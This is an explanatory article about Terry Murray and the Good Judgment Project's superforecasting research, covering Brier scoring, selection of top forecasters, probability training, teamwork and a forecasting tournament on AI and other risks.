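# Terry Murray and the methods of superforecasting

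## Who Terry Murray is and what she has said in public

Superforecasting is a set of methods for assigning numerical probabilities to future events, such as elections, wars and changes in oil prices, and measuring the accuracy of those forecasts. The name comes from the Good Judgment Project, a university team led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. The team won a forecasting competition run by the US intelligence community's research agency from 2011 to 2015, and called the most accurate 2% or so of its volunteers each season "superforecasters". Terry L. Murray managed the project at the University of California, Berkeley. She then co-founded and ran Good Judgment Inc, which grew out of the project and sells forecasts and training. She also co-wrote two of the main papers on why the project's forecasters were so accurate.

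Murray worked in regulation, mostly telecommunications and energy policy, before moving into forecasting. According to The Org's *Terry M*, a career profile, she earned a degree in economics from Oberlin College and did doctoral studies at Yale. She managed large teams at the California Public Utilities Commission, directed regulatory economics at the consultancy MRW & Associates, and was president of another consultancy, Murray & Cratty. The profile lists her as project manager at Berkeley from 2009 to 2015 and as co-founder of Good Judgment Inc from November 2014. She was also the company's chief executive. Warren Hatch had succeeded her by July 2020, when Aviva Investors published *Superforecaster Warren Hatch*. Murray stayed on as senior adviser and chair of the board.

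The Berkeley job came about partly because of bad timing. In Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*, Mellers says that she and Tetlock applied for the government contract in the summer of 2009 and waited three or four months for an answer. By then they were leaving Berkeley for the University of Pennsylvania, but some of the money still had to go through Berkeley. So five or ten people worked there under Don Moore, a professor, while another 20 or 25 worked in Philadelphia.

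### The ACE tournament

The competition was called Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE). The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, paid for it. Five university-based programmes entered. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains that each was free to choose how to recruit forecasters, question them and combine their answers, but all five faced the same questions and scoring rule. Alyson Krueger reported in the *Pennsylvania Gazette* in the summer of 2022 that the teams sent IARPA their combined forecasts every morning at nine.

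The intelligence community chose the questions, and each had an answer that anyone could check by a set date. Forecasters predicted, for example, whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012 and whether North Korea would launch a new multi-stage missile before 10 May 2014. Other questions concerned the price of Brent crude or clashes between China and Japan at sea. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, the first of the two papers with Murray's name on them, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) count 199 questions that closed in the first two seasons. A question stayed open for 102 days on average, though one lasted two days and another 418. Most had two possible outcomes, some had three to five, and a few were conditional (if one thing happens, will another follow?). Forecasters could revise their forecasts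 as often as they liked until a question closed. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) report in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* that the total had passed 500 by the end of the fourth season.

IARPA set each team the target of beating the plain average of a crowd's forecasts by 20% in the first year, 30% in the second, 40% in the third and 50% in the fourth. The Good Judgment Project passed the fourth-year target in its first year, according to Tetlock (2015) in *Edge Master Class 2015*, a set of recorded seminars. After the second season, IARPA stopped funding the other four teams. A company page copied by Longterm Wiki attributes this to the size of Good Judgment's lead, which had grown once the superforecasters began working together. Mellers told Luckbox that for the last two years the project competed against control groups, intelligence analysts and set benchmarks.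 The 2019 chapter's claim that the project beat the competition by a wide margin "each year" therefore covers two years in which it had no rival university.

Murray, Mellers and Tetlock, all members of the winning team, gave different reasons why the others fell so far behind. Murray told Krueger that the other teams arrived with a fixed idea of what would work, such as a particular algorithm or a reliance on subject experts, while her team set up 12 experimental conditions and waited to see what worked. Mellers credited recruitment, saying the project had signed up more people than anyone else. Tetlock blamed the rivals' mismanagement and added, "We had a way better project manager." He very likely meant Murray, who held that title at Berkeley, though he didn't name her. The three explanations could all be true, but none comes with evidence about how the losing teams worked. Tetlock and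 colleagues also credit the rivals with real findings, including a way to distinguish forecasters who contribute to a group from those who free-ride, and a demonstration that combining forecasts works best after correcting for each person's over- or underconfidence.

### How the tournament scored a forecast

The measure was the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of the squared difference between the probability the forecaster gave an outcome and the result, which counts as 1 if the outcome happened and 0 if it did not. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 2, which is the worst.

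Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 60% chance of happening and a 40% chance of not happening. If the event happens, the score is (0.6 − 1)² + (0.4 − 0)² = 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32. If it does not, the score is (0.6 − 0)² + (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.5 on every two-outcome question. The 2019 chapter sets out the same sums but prints the results as 0.16 and 0.36, half of each. Some writers use a one-term version of the score that runs from 0 to 1, so figures from different papers are comparable only if they use the same version.

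Squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A 90% forecast scores 0.02 if the event happens and 1.62 if it does not. Squaring also gives forecasters no reason to report a probability they don't believe. If a forecaster believes the true chance is q and reports p, the expected score is 2(p − q)² + 2q(1 − q). The report affects only the first term, which is zero only when p equals q. Someone who believes 60% and reports 60% can expect 0.48, while reporting 100% to look decisive worsens the expected score to 0.80. Statisticians call a scoring rule "proper" if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe.

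The project averaged each person's scores over all the days a question was open and then over questions, so a forecaster who reached the right answer early did better than one who reached it in the last week. Sensible forecasts could still score badly. One first-year question, which opened on 1 September 2011, asked whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian by the end of December. The best forecasters started near 20%, roughly how often such things had happened in past four-month periods, and lowered their forecasts as the weeks passed without incident. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues report that teams with training in probability averaged 1.44 on the question, about what a steady forecast of 15% would have earned. That was worse than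 the 1.31 averaged by untrained people working alone, who were lucky to have been slower to revise their forecasts. The tournament needed hundreds of questions because luck can affect scores this way on any single one.

### What carries Murray's name

Her published record begins with the two papers. She is the eleventh of thirteen authors on the 2014 paper, listed at Berkeley's Haas School of Business. According to a note at the end, Mellers and Tetlock developed the idea and the design, and Mellers wrote the draft. Murray was one of a dozen people who did the testing, data collection, model building and analysis, and one of seven who made critical revisions. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (Mellers, Stone, Murray and colleagues, 2015), on which she is third author, examines why the superforecasters stayed accurate from year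 to year. Neither paper shows which ideas, if any, were Murray's own.

Krueger's article quotes Murray at some length. She says the project did not know which of its 12 conditions would do best. Some volunteers worked without seeing other people's comments, some could see them, and some worked in teams. The worry was that the teams would fall into groupthink, with all the members "jumping off a cliff together", but they did best. She describes the following years as doing more of what worked and dropping what did not. She compares the company's forecasters to bookmakers, or to weather forecasters who give the odds of rain and let the client decide whether to carry an umbrella.

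She also describes one forecast that succeeded and one that failed. The success dates from 17 March 2020, when the United States had recorded fewer than 100 deaths from Covid-19. The midpoint of the superforecasters' estimates for deaths worldwide by the end of March 2021 was roughly 2.5 million, and the actual count was 2,818,245. Murray argues that a government which believed the estimate would have prepared for something much bigger than a bad flu season. That seems fair, and the estimate was good, but it is only one estimate. Murray herself says the company could find no other public forecast that looked a year ahead, so there are no others to compare it with.

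The failure was a forecast from early 2022, when the superforecasters put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine below 50%. "They were on the wrong side of maybe that time," Murray says. In its own review, the company attributed the miss to the difficulty of predicting a decision that rests with one man. The article does not give the exact probability, so it is unclear how bad the miss was. A 40% forecast would have scored 0.72, and a 5% forecast 1.81.

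No recorded talk or signed blog post by Murray has been found. She did appear at events. In Good Judgment's *Meet Superforecaster® Malcolm Murray*, a forecaster who happens to share her surname recalls a conference in Berkeley after the fourth season with Tetlock, Terry Murray "and everybody", but does not mention what she said there. Tetlock's *Revolutionizing the Assessment of Alpha-Pundits*, a November 2015 paper on company letterhead, carries his name but not hers.

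The remaining source is the company's website, whose text is unsigned. Murray may have written or approved some of it while she was chief executive, but it is hard to date. For example, the page about IARPA ending the competition includes a chart from November 2020, when Hatch was already in charge. It is safest to treat the unsigned text as the company's position.

### Why the lists of causes differ

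These sources differ on how many things made the project accurate. The 2014 paper lists three: training, teaming and tracking. Tracking, a term from schools that group pupils by ability, means placing the top scorers together in elite teams. The website, in a passage reproduced on the blog bobmorris.biz, lists "four keys": talent-spotting, training, teaming and aggregation, which means combining many forecasts into one. The 2019 chapter lists five drivers.

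| Source | Finding good forecasters | Training | Teams | Elite teams | Combining forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014 | Only as part of tracking | Yes | Yes | Yes, as tracking | Left to other papers |
| Tetlock and colleagues, 2014 | Yes | Yes | Yes, with prediction markets | Extra "twist" | Yes |
| Company website, via bobmorris.biz | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not listed separately | Yes |
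| Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Most of the disagreement arises because the authors set out to explain different things. The 2014 paper reports psychological experiments whose results are individual forecasters' scores. A formula for combining forecasts doesn't change those scores, so the paper mentions its algorithms and refers the reader elsewhere for them. It leaves out recruitment for a similar reason. Showing that the project had attracted better people than its rivals would require comparing its volunteers with theirs, which an experiment inside the project cannot do.

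The other difference is in "tracking", which covers both picking out the best 2% and having them work together. The website lists the picking as talent-spotting and includes the elite teams under teamwork. The 2019 chapter lists the two separately, for a total of five. How to count them is partly a matter of taste, because the same people received both treatments at once.

Tetlock and colleagues go further than the others by putting a number on each cause. Better recruitment and retention account for about 10% of the advantage over forecasters in other programmes. Training adds about 10% over no training, and teams or prediction markets add about 10% over working alone. The aggregation algorithm adds 35% over a plain average of forecasts. These figures can't be meaningfully added together because each has a different baseline. Murray told Krueger, "We use fancy aggregation methods, but it's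 really about collective intelligence," and went on to talk about people pooling what they know. In her colleagues' breakdown, however, the aggregation algorithm has the largest of the four figures.

The 2015 paper has another list of four items: cognitive abilities and styles, task-specific skills, motivation and commitment, and enriched environments. They explain why superforecasters in particular are good, which is a narrower question than why the project won.

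The website and the research differ in substance on the benefits of teamwork. The company says that forecasters in teams outperform those who work alone "or in prediction markets", where participants trade on outcomes and the price serves as the forecast. Tetlock and colleagues wrote in 2014 that teams and markets had helped about equally. Tetlock said much the same a year later, when he explained that ordinary teams did about as well as the markets and superforecaster teams did much better. The company's claim is true of those elite teams, but the company doesn't mention that restriction.

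## Talent spotting: choosing forecasters by their record

When its first season ended in April 2012, the Good Judgment Project ranked its volunteers by Brier score and took the top five from each of its 12 experimental conditions. It put these 60 people, the first superforecasters, into five teams of 12, trained them all in probability, and scored them again on a second season of new questions. It kept selecting top performers each year. The Good Judgment company still recruits in a similar way. Krueger reported in 2022 that it finds new superforecasters through a public forecasting site it runs.

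*What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick* (Horowitz, Stewart and colleagues, 2018) describes the selection rules. Only people who had forecast on at least 45 questions qualified. The average volunteer answered 48 that season, so the rule favoured persistence as well as accuracy. Anyone who skipped a question received the average score for it, so nobody could climb the ranking by answering only easy ones. If someone turned down the invitation, it went to the next most accurate person who qualified.

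The 2% line is arbitrary. The online discussion *Are “superforecasters” a real phenomenon?* opens with a complaint by the blogger Scott Alexander that the project simply gave the top 2% a name, rather than discovering that 2% of people are superforecasters. A participant who had been a superforecaster from the beginning agreed that there was no sharp break there, but said that much the same people came out ahead several years in a row.

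### The second season

Mellers and colleagues published the second-season results in a 2014 paper. The table gives average Brier scores (lower is better) at different stages of questions that stayed open at least a month.

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Trained, in ordinary teams | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

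Superforecasters were about as accurate in the first week of a question as untrained people were in the last week. They were better calibrated than trained members of ordinary teams, so their probabilities more closely matched how often events happened. They also had better resolution, meaning they were better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't. Mellers and colleagues attributed much of the superforecasters' accuracy to resolution.

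### Regression to the mean

These results are surprising because the winners of a contest tend to do worse the next time, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean. A season's score depends on both skill and luck. The top forecasters are usually both good and lucky, and luck doesn't carry over, so as a group they should slip back towards the average.

The size of the slip depends on the correlation between one season's scores and the next. A forecaster's expected lead over the average is the old lead multiplied by that correlation, so last season's winners would keep their whole lead if it were 1 and none of it if it were 0. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, a review based largely on Tetlock and Dan Gardner's book *Superforecasting*, gives the year-to-year correlation as 0.65. A forecaster who finished two standard deviations above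 average, ahead of about 98% of the field, should therefore be about 1.3 standard deviations above average a year later (0.65 × 2), ahead of about 90%.

In *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, Murray and her colleagues report that superforecasters maintained their accuracy for two years in a row, over hundreds of questions. According to AI Impacts, roughly 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. That is much more than the year-to-year correlation in scores would produce by itself. If scores follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.65, only about 27% of the people in the top 2% one year should be there again the next.

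Some of the difference may be statistical. The 0.65 covers all the forecasters, including many who answered few questions, while superforecasters answered 95 each in the second season, so luck affected their scores less. The project may also have let people keep their status without finishing in the top 2% again. But the superforecasters' circumstances had also changed, in ways that could have made up for any loss of luck. Because the project took five people from every condition, 45 of the 60 came from conditions in which people worked alone or traded in a prediction market. Those 45 had teammates for the first time in the second season, and all 60 had probability training, which was new to most of them.

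### Four explanations

From their four explanations (ability, task-specific skills, motivation and environment), Murray and her co-authors conclude that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created".

The evidence on ability is the easiest to interpret because volunteers took a two-hour set of psychological and political tests before they could enter, so membership of an elite team can't have raised their scores. *Superforecasters*, a research summary from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that superforecasters scored higher on both fluid intelligence (solving unfamiliar problems) and crystallized intelligence (accumulated knowledge). They were also more competitive and more willing to change their minds.

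One of the task-specific skills is making fine distinctions between probabilities. Mellers and colleagues describe a test of this in their 2019 chapter. The researchers rounded the superforecasters' predictions to the nearest 10%, so that a forecast of 63% became 60%, and scored them again. Accuracy fell significantly, which indicates that the finer distinctions had made the forecasts more accurate.

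Superforecasters put in much more effort, making an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, against 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. According to the association's summary, people in the elite teams were also more likely than others to share relevant news and ask their teammates questions. Both observations date from after the selection, so we can't tell from them whether hard-working, helpful people had won places on the elite teams or the teams had made people work harder and help more.

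*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), which Murray did not co-write, looks at the whole pool of volunteers. It lists much the same predictors of accuracy, including open-mindedness, political knowledge, training, teamwork, time spent thinking and frequent updating. AI Impacts reports that the paper's best model, which combined personal traits, working conditions and behaviour, had a correlation of 0.64 with accuracy. That accounts for about 41% of the variation in accuracy between forecasters.

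### Separating skill from surroundings

The project sent all 60 top scorers to elite teams. The cleanest test would have been to send a random half and leave the others where they were. The next best test is to compare the people who just made the cut with those who just missed it.

One participant in the online discussion offers a rough comparison of this kind, describing a graph of the project's results. It shows a wide gap between superforecasters and a group labelled "top-team individuals" in the second and third years, but not in the first, before the project had formed the elite teams. This suggests that the teams helped, though the two groups may have differed in ways that a first-year score doesn't measure, such as how much time they were willing to give.

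Horowitz and colleagues made a more careful comparison using regression discontinuity. Forecasters just above and just below the cut-off had almost the same first-year scores, and which side they landed on depended heavily on luck. If second-year accuracy jumps right at the cut-off, the invitation to an elite team is the likely cause. The researchers measured accuracy in standard deviations, question by question, and found a jump of 0.265 with a standard error of 0.035, which gives a plausible range of about 0.20 to 0.33. They counted everyone invited, including those who declined, so the effect of joining was probably larger.

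This is good evidence that superforecasters owed part of their advantage to what happened after selection, but it doesn't show which part of the treatment worked. Forecasters who just made the cut got teammates, training, talented company and a flattering title all at once, while those who just missed it stayed in the individual and ordinary-team conditions, some without training. Horowitz and colleagues point out that some ordinary teams had training too, so training can't be the whole explanation, but they can't say whether the elite teams did better because they had more information or because they analysed it better. The method also applies only to people near the cutoff, so it provides little evidence of how the very best forecasters would have done on their own.

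The superforecaster in the online discussion doubted that skill was the main factor. In this person's view, most people don't try very hard at forecasting, and those who do try get better. Superforecasters followed the news and updated often, while many others let their forecasts become outdated. Superforecasters sometimes changed a forecast after the event had been decided but before the question closed, which noticeably improved their scores.

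That last habit can't account for much of their lead. In the second season, superforecasters led trained ordinary teams by 0.15 in the first week of a question and by 0.09 in the last. If late corrections were the main reason, the lead would have grown towards the end. Effort in general is harder to rule out as an explanation, since someone who puts in more hours can also do more research before making a first forecast.

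### Finding talent faster

Choosing people by their record takes a long time. The project needed thousands of volunteers, about a hundred questions and most of a year, and some questions take decades to resolve. Atanasov and Himmelstein looked for quicker methods in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (2023). Atanasov had worked on the Good Judgment Project and co-written the 2014 paper with Murray. He and Himmelstein collected 89 correlations from 16 papers between forecasting accuracy and possible indicators of skill. The table shows a selection, with plus and minus signs set so that a higher number always means a better guide to accuracy.

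| Sign of skill | Correlation with accuracy | When it is available |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on a different set of questions | 0.75 | After questions resolve |
| Leaderboard rank in the previous season | 0.37 to 0.44 | After questions resolve |
| Making small updates rather than large ones | 0.45 | Once people have updated their forecasts |
| Closeness to the crowd's forecast on other questions | 0.44 | Once people have made forecasts |
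| Updating often | 0.32 | Once people have updated their forecasts |
| Score on a visual pattern test | 0.23 | Before any forecasting |
| Score on political knowledge tests | 0.10 to 0.20 | Before any forecasting |
| Level of education | 0.03 to 0.13 | Before any forecasting |

The numbers come from studies with different designs, so small differences between them mean little. Past accuracy is still the best guide overall. But the season-to-season correlations are well below the 0.65 in Tetlock and Gardner's book, perhaps partly because they compare ranks rather than scores. If the lower figures are nearer the truth, a lead of two standard deviations would shrink to between 0.7 and 0.9 standard deviations, which makes it even more remarkable that the superforecasters did not fall back toward the average. In prediction markets, where the project ranked people by their earnings, the correlations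 were only 0.18 and 0.25.

Another early measure is how close a person's forecasts are to the crowd's. A crowd's combined forecast is usually more accurate than most of its members, so someone whose own forecasts tend to be near it is probably good. The calculation is the same as for a Brier score, but it uses the crowd's probability in place of the outcome, so it can be done before the outcome is known. A forecaster who says 80% when the crowd says 70% gets 2 × (0.8 − 0.7)² = 0.02. The 0.44 in the table comes from a study of 175 people and only 11 questions. An earlier study compared pairs of forecasters using data from the Good Judgment Project. The forecaster who was closer to the crowd over 30 questions was the more accurate of the two afterwards about 65% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

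But this method penalizes forecasters who disagree with the crowd and are right. Atanasov and Himmelstein note that it is slightly better at identifying poor forecasters than excellent ones. They also discuss a measure that rewards useful disagreement, based on how much the crowd's accuracy would change without a particular member, but it can't be calculated until the outcomes are known.

Before anyone has made a forecast, tests are more useful than CVs. One test measures whether people's probabilities are consistent with each other. Its scores correlated with accuracy at 0.39 when it had nine questions and 0.50 when it had 18. Academic citation records had almost no relationship with accuracy, and in Tetlock's earlier research on political experts, the more famous ones tended to be more overconfident. Himmelstein and colleagues (2021) found in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* that psychological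 tests are useful while forecasters have short records, but past performance becomes the better guide as results come in.

### Superforecasters on AI

Good Judgment's superforecasters earned their title mostly on geopolitical questions that resolved within months. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, published in September 2025, scores the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The superforecasters badly underestimated AI progress. According to the institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, they gave an average probability of 9.7% to the progress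 that occurred on four measures, while the experts gave it 24.6%. Three of the measures were benchmarks for language models. The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Superforecasters had also expected slower progress in climate technology than the experts had, and there they were closer to the truth. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, against the experts' $3.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. A general tendency to expect slow change would explain both results. Four questions about one fast-moving technology are weak evidence, but on those four a superforecaster's record was less useful than knowledge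 of the field. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple formula that extended existing trends. Accuracy on the resolved questions had no clear relationship with people's estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100, so the scores so far give little reason to trust one side's long-range forecasts over the other's.

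## Probability training and teamwork

The effects of training and teamwork are easier to separate among ordinary forecasters than among superforecasters. The Good Judgment Project randomly chose who took a short course in probability and who worked in a team, so consistent differences in accuracy between the groups very likely come from the training or teamwork rather than from the people. Mellers, Murray and their colleagues reported the results for the first two seasons in their 2014 paper.

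### The experiment

The first season ran from September 2011 to April 2012 and began with 2,246 volunteers. The project combined three training options (none, scenario or probability) with four ways of working, giving the 12 conditions Murray described to Krueger. Forecasters worked alone, worked alone but could see the spread of other people's forecasts, joined teams of up to 25, or traded in prediction markets. The paper leaves out the 653 people in the markets. The other 1,593 filled nine conditions, with about 177 in each. During the season, 85 questions closed and 7% of forecasters dropped out.

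For the second season, from June 2012 to April 2013, the project dropped scenario training and the condition that showed people the crowd's forecasts, and it limited teams to 15 members. Slightly more than 200 people worked in each of the four remaining combinations: alone or in a team, with or without probability training. Over the season, 114 questions closed, and only 3% of forecasters dropped out, presumably because most had taken part before. Some of the "untrained" people had taken scenario training the previous year, which probably made the benefit of training look smaller.

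Forecasters who answered at least 25 questions received $150 for the first season and $250 for the second, however accurate they were. The only reward for accuracy was a place on a leaderboard.

Team members worked together on a website where they could share news and forecasts, explain their reasoning and criticize each other's. The project also coached them to criticize constructively and insist on good evidence. Because every team was coached, the results cannot separate the effect of working in a team from the effect of the coaching.

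### What the training taught

*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) followed the training through all four seasons. Its acknowledgements describe Murray, Pavel Atanasov and Katrina Fincher as "instrumental" in helping to develop the materials, which is more specific credit than Murray gets in the 2014 paper.

Each first-season module took about 45 minutes at the start of the season. It included questions to check understanding, and forecasters could return to it at any time. Scenario training taught them to imagine more possible futures, question their assumptions and make sure the probabilities of all outcomes added up to 100%. This scenario training closely resembled training that intelligence analysts already received.

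Probability training used the acronym CHAMP, which stood for comparison classes, historical trends, averaging, mathematical models and predictable biases. A comparison class is a set of similar past cases, and its base rate is how often the event happened in them. Averaging meant combining estimates from polls, models and experts instead of picking a favourite. The biases included overconfidence and ignoring base rates.

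Chang and colleagues illustrate comparison classes with the US belief in 2003 that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Eight of the world's 194 countries had or were suspected of having nuclear weapons, a base rate of 4%. Including chemical and biological weapons raises the rate to 13%, and looking only at the Middle East raises it to 17%. These rates couldn't show that Iraq had no such weapons, but they were all far below the near-certainty of the official assessments. They also differ by a factor of four, so the choice of class matters. According to the 2019 chapter by Mellers and colleagues, trainees were taught to consider several classes before turning to the details of the case.

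### A worked example

This example, with an invented question and numbers, shows how a trained forecaster might work. On 1 July, the forecaster is asked whether the prime minister of a small country will leave office by 31 December.

The forecaster first finds comparison classes. In similar countries with coalition governments, prime ministers left office in 24 of the past 200 six-month periods, or 12%. In this country alone, they left in 8 of 40, or 20%. The second class is a closer match but has fewer cases, so the forecaster averages the two and starts at 16%.

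The forecaster then considers the specific case, in which a junior coalition partner is threatening to walk out over the budget. Such threats often come to nothing, so the forecaster raises the estimate only to 25%.

By 1 October nothing has happened and half the time has gone. If the risk is spread evenly, a 75% chance of surviving six months implies an 87% chance of surviving three (the square root of 0.75), so the forecast falls to 13%.

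The next day the partner leaves the coalition. The forecaster judges that a walkout is four times as likely when a prime minister is about to fall as when one is not. Multiplying the odds of 13 to 87 by four gives 52 to 87, or a probability of 37%. If the prime minister then falls, each day at 37% scores 0.79, compared with 1.51 at 13%. If the prime minister survives, each day scores 0.27 instead of 0.03. The update helps only if the walkout really is that informative, which the forecaster has to judge because no course can supply the figure of four.

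### Accuracy in both seasons

Both treatments improved accuracy. The table gives average Brier scores (lower is better) for the middle two weeks of questions that stayed open at least a month.

| Way of working | Season 1, no training | Season 1, scenario training | Season 1, probability training | Season 2, no training | Season 2, probability training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
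| Alone, seeing the crowd's forecasts | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.34 | Not tested | Not tested |
| In a team | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.28 |

Over the whole first season, people given probability training did better than people given scenario training, who did better than people given no training. Team members were more accurate than people who saw only the crowd's forecasts, who were more accurate than people who didn't see them. The second season confirmed the benefits of probability training and teams, and according to the 2019 chapter, teams beat individuals in all four years.

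The benefits of training and teamwork only partly add up. In the middle weeks of the second season, training alone lowered the score by 0.03, teamwork alone by 0.07, and both together by 0.11, roughly the sum of the two. But trained teams did no better than untrained teams in the first week of a question, when they scored 0.40 and 0.38, or in the last, when both scored 0.16. Over the whole season, untrained people working alone were much less accurate than the other groups, which differed less from one another. People who already had one treatment gained less from the other. Perhaps teammates pass on some of what the course teaches, for instance by pointing out a base rate.

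### Calibration and resolution

Mellers and colleagues also split the Brier score into calibration error, minus resolution, plus a term for how hard the questions were. A weather forecaster who says 50% every day in a city where it rains on half the days has perfect calibration and no resolution. Training improved calibration and resolution in both seasons. Working in teams improved resolution in both seasons and calibration in the second. The statistical evidence was much stronger for resolution than for calibration.

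In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) studied overconfidence using three seasons of forecasts from 2,860 people. They compared the probabilities people gave to the outcomes they thought most likely with how often those outcomes happened.

| Group | Average confidence | Correct | Overconfidence (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
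| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Training halved the overconfidence of people working alone, mostly by making them less confident. Working in a team made people more confident but improved their accuracy by more. For untrained people, teamwork's effect on overconfidence was too small to rule out chance. On this measure, the benefits of training and teamwork do add up almost exactly, at 2.3 points for training, 1.5 for teamwork and 3.6 for both.

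Earlier studies had found average overconfidence of only about nine points, so neither treatment had much to remove. The worst errors came from people who claimed to be certain. Forecasts of 100% were right only 84% of the time.

### How teams help and how they fail

Teammates can pool evidence, divide up the research and find flaws in each other's arguments. In the first season, untrained people scored 0.40 alone, 0.39 when they could see the crowd's forecasts but not the reasons for them, and 0.33 in a team. So most of the team's advantage came from something other than seeing more forecasts, such as news, arguments, encouragement or the coaching. Team members who commented more also tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of about 0.2, but keen people may both comment more and work harder on their forecasts.

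Horowitz and colleagues used software to analyse what the teams wrote to each other. More cooperative teams did better, as did teams that talked explicitly in terms of probabilities. But in the second and third seasons, the researchers found that ordinary teams did only slightly better than individuals.

Teams can fail through free riding, when members leave the work to others, and through groupthink, when members keep doubts to themselves for the sake of harmony. Members may also copy the first forecasts they see instead of using their own evidence. The project's teams had several safeguards. Most people used pseudonyms, no one was in charge, and each member entered a separate forecast, so teams didn't need to agree. Members could see each other's accuracy, which gave influence to those with good records. At first the project also ranked people against their own teammates. In the third season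 it ranked whole teams against each other instead, out of concern that the individual rankings encouraged rivalry. According to AI Impacts, superforecasters later appointed "red teams" to argue against the apparent consensus.

Moore and colleagues suspect that groupthink did little harm because the team members were not friends or coworkers and their only goal was accuracy. If so, the results may not carry over to an office where people have bosses to please.

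Free riding is harder to rule out. Members who skipped a question received the median score of the teammates who answered it, and people in teams answered fewer questions than people working alone. The researchers excluded these borrowed scores from the results and compared each forecast with others on the same question, so choosing easy questions gave no advantage. But members could still sensibly leave a question to teammates who knew more about it, which would raise the team's measured accuracy without improving anyone's judgment.

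### Training over four seasons

In the tournament's second season, the project merged the two training modules into one. In the third, it expanded the course into CHAMPS KNOW, which added advice on politics, such as studying the main players and the rules of institutions. The training never took more than about an hour. Chang and colleagues found that trained forecasters' Brier scores were better than untrained forecasters' by 10% in the first season and by 12%, 6% and 7% in the next three.

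The comparison included only people who had answered more than 30 questions, which could have skewed it. In the first season, random assignment had put about equal numbers in each training group, but 152 untrained people passed this threshold and only 119 with probability training did. If the less committed trainees were the ones who fell short, the training would look better than it was. This probably doesn't explain the whole effect, because the largest gain came in the second season, when the groups were nearly equal (194 and 205), and the 2014 paper found a benefit without such a threshold.

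Nobody has tested which parts of the course work. In the fourth season, trained forecasters could tick the principles they had used in each forecast. Only comparison classes were associated with significantly better scores, averaging 0.17, compared with 0.37 for forecasts with no principle ticked. The political advice made no measurable difference. AI Impacts points out that questions with a good comparison class may be easier.

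An hour's course helped forecasters for eight or nine months, and one likely reason is that it taught procedures. Chang and colleagues note that warning people about biases does little by itself, while teaching them steps to follow works better. Forecasters could also practise on dozens of questions and see their scores regularly, which Moore and colleagues think may have helped them remember the lessons. The effect's persistence is less surprising because it was modest, a fall from 0.42 to 0.38 in the first season.

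Another possibility is that training worked by making people update more often. Trained forecasters made 1.58 forecasts per question in the first season and 4.27 in the third, compared with 1.35 and 1.90 for untrained forecasters. Chang and colleagues estimated that more frequent updating accounted for roughly a sixth of the benefit of training in the first season and a quarter in the third. They found no significant effect of this kind in the other two seasons. The 2014 paper likewise found that training and teams still helped after allowing for how early people forecast and how often they updated.

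Motivation is harder to rule out, because the untrained group had no substitute course and trained people may have felt that the project expected more of them. They didn't put in more time, at least in the fourth season, when they reported 3.7 hours a week and untrained people reported 4.1. Scenario training took as long as probability training, so the two should have worked equally well if the benefit came only from taking a course. Probability training did better in the 2014 paper, but the two were about equal among the more active forecasters studied by Chang and colleagues. Some of the benefit may therefore come from taking any course.

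### Where the 23% comes from

Popular accounts sometimes say that teams were 23% more accurate than individuals, a figure AI Impacts traces to Tetlock and Gardner's *Superforecasting*. But Tetlock and colleagues put the advantage over people working alone at roughly 10%, as does a Medical Xpress (2015) report on the first two seasons. *Superforecasting* also says that teams beat "the wisdom of the crowd" by about 10%, which doesn't conflict with the 23% figure because a crowd's combined forecast is harder to beat than a typical individual's.

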